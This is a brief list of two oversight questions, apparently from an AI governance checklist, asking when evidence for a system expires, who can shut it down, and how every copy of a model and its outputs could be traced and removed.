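- When does your evidence expire, and who can shut the system down if nobody renews it?
- If you had to remove one company's model this month, how would you find every copy of it and everything it has already written?
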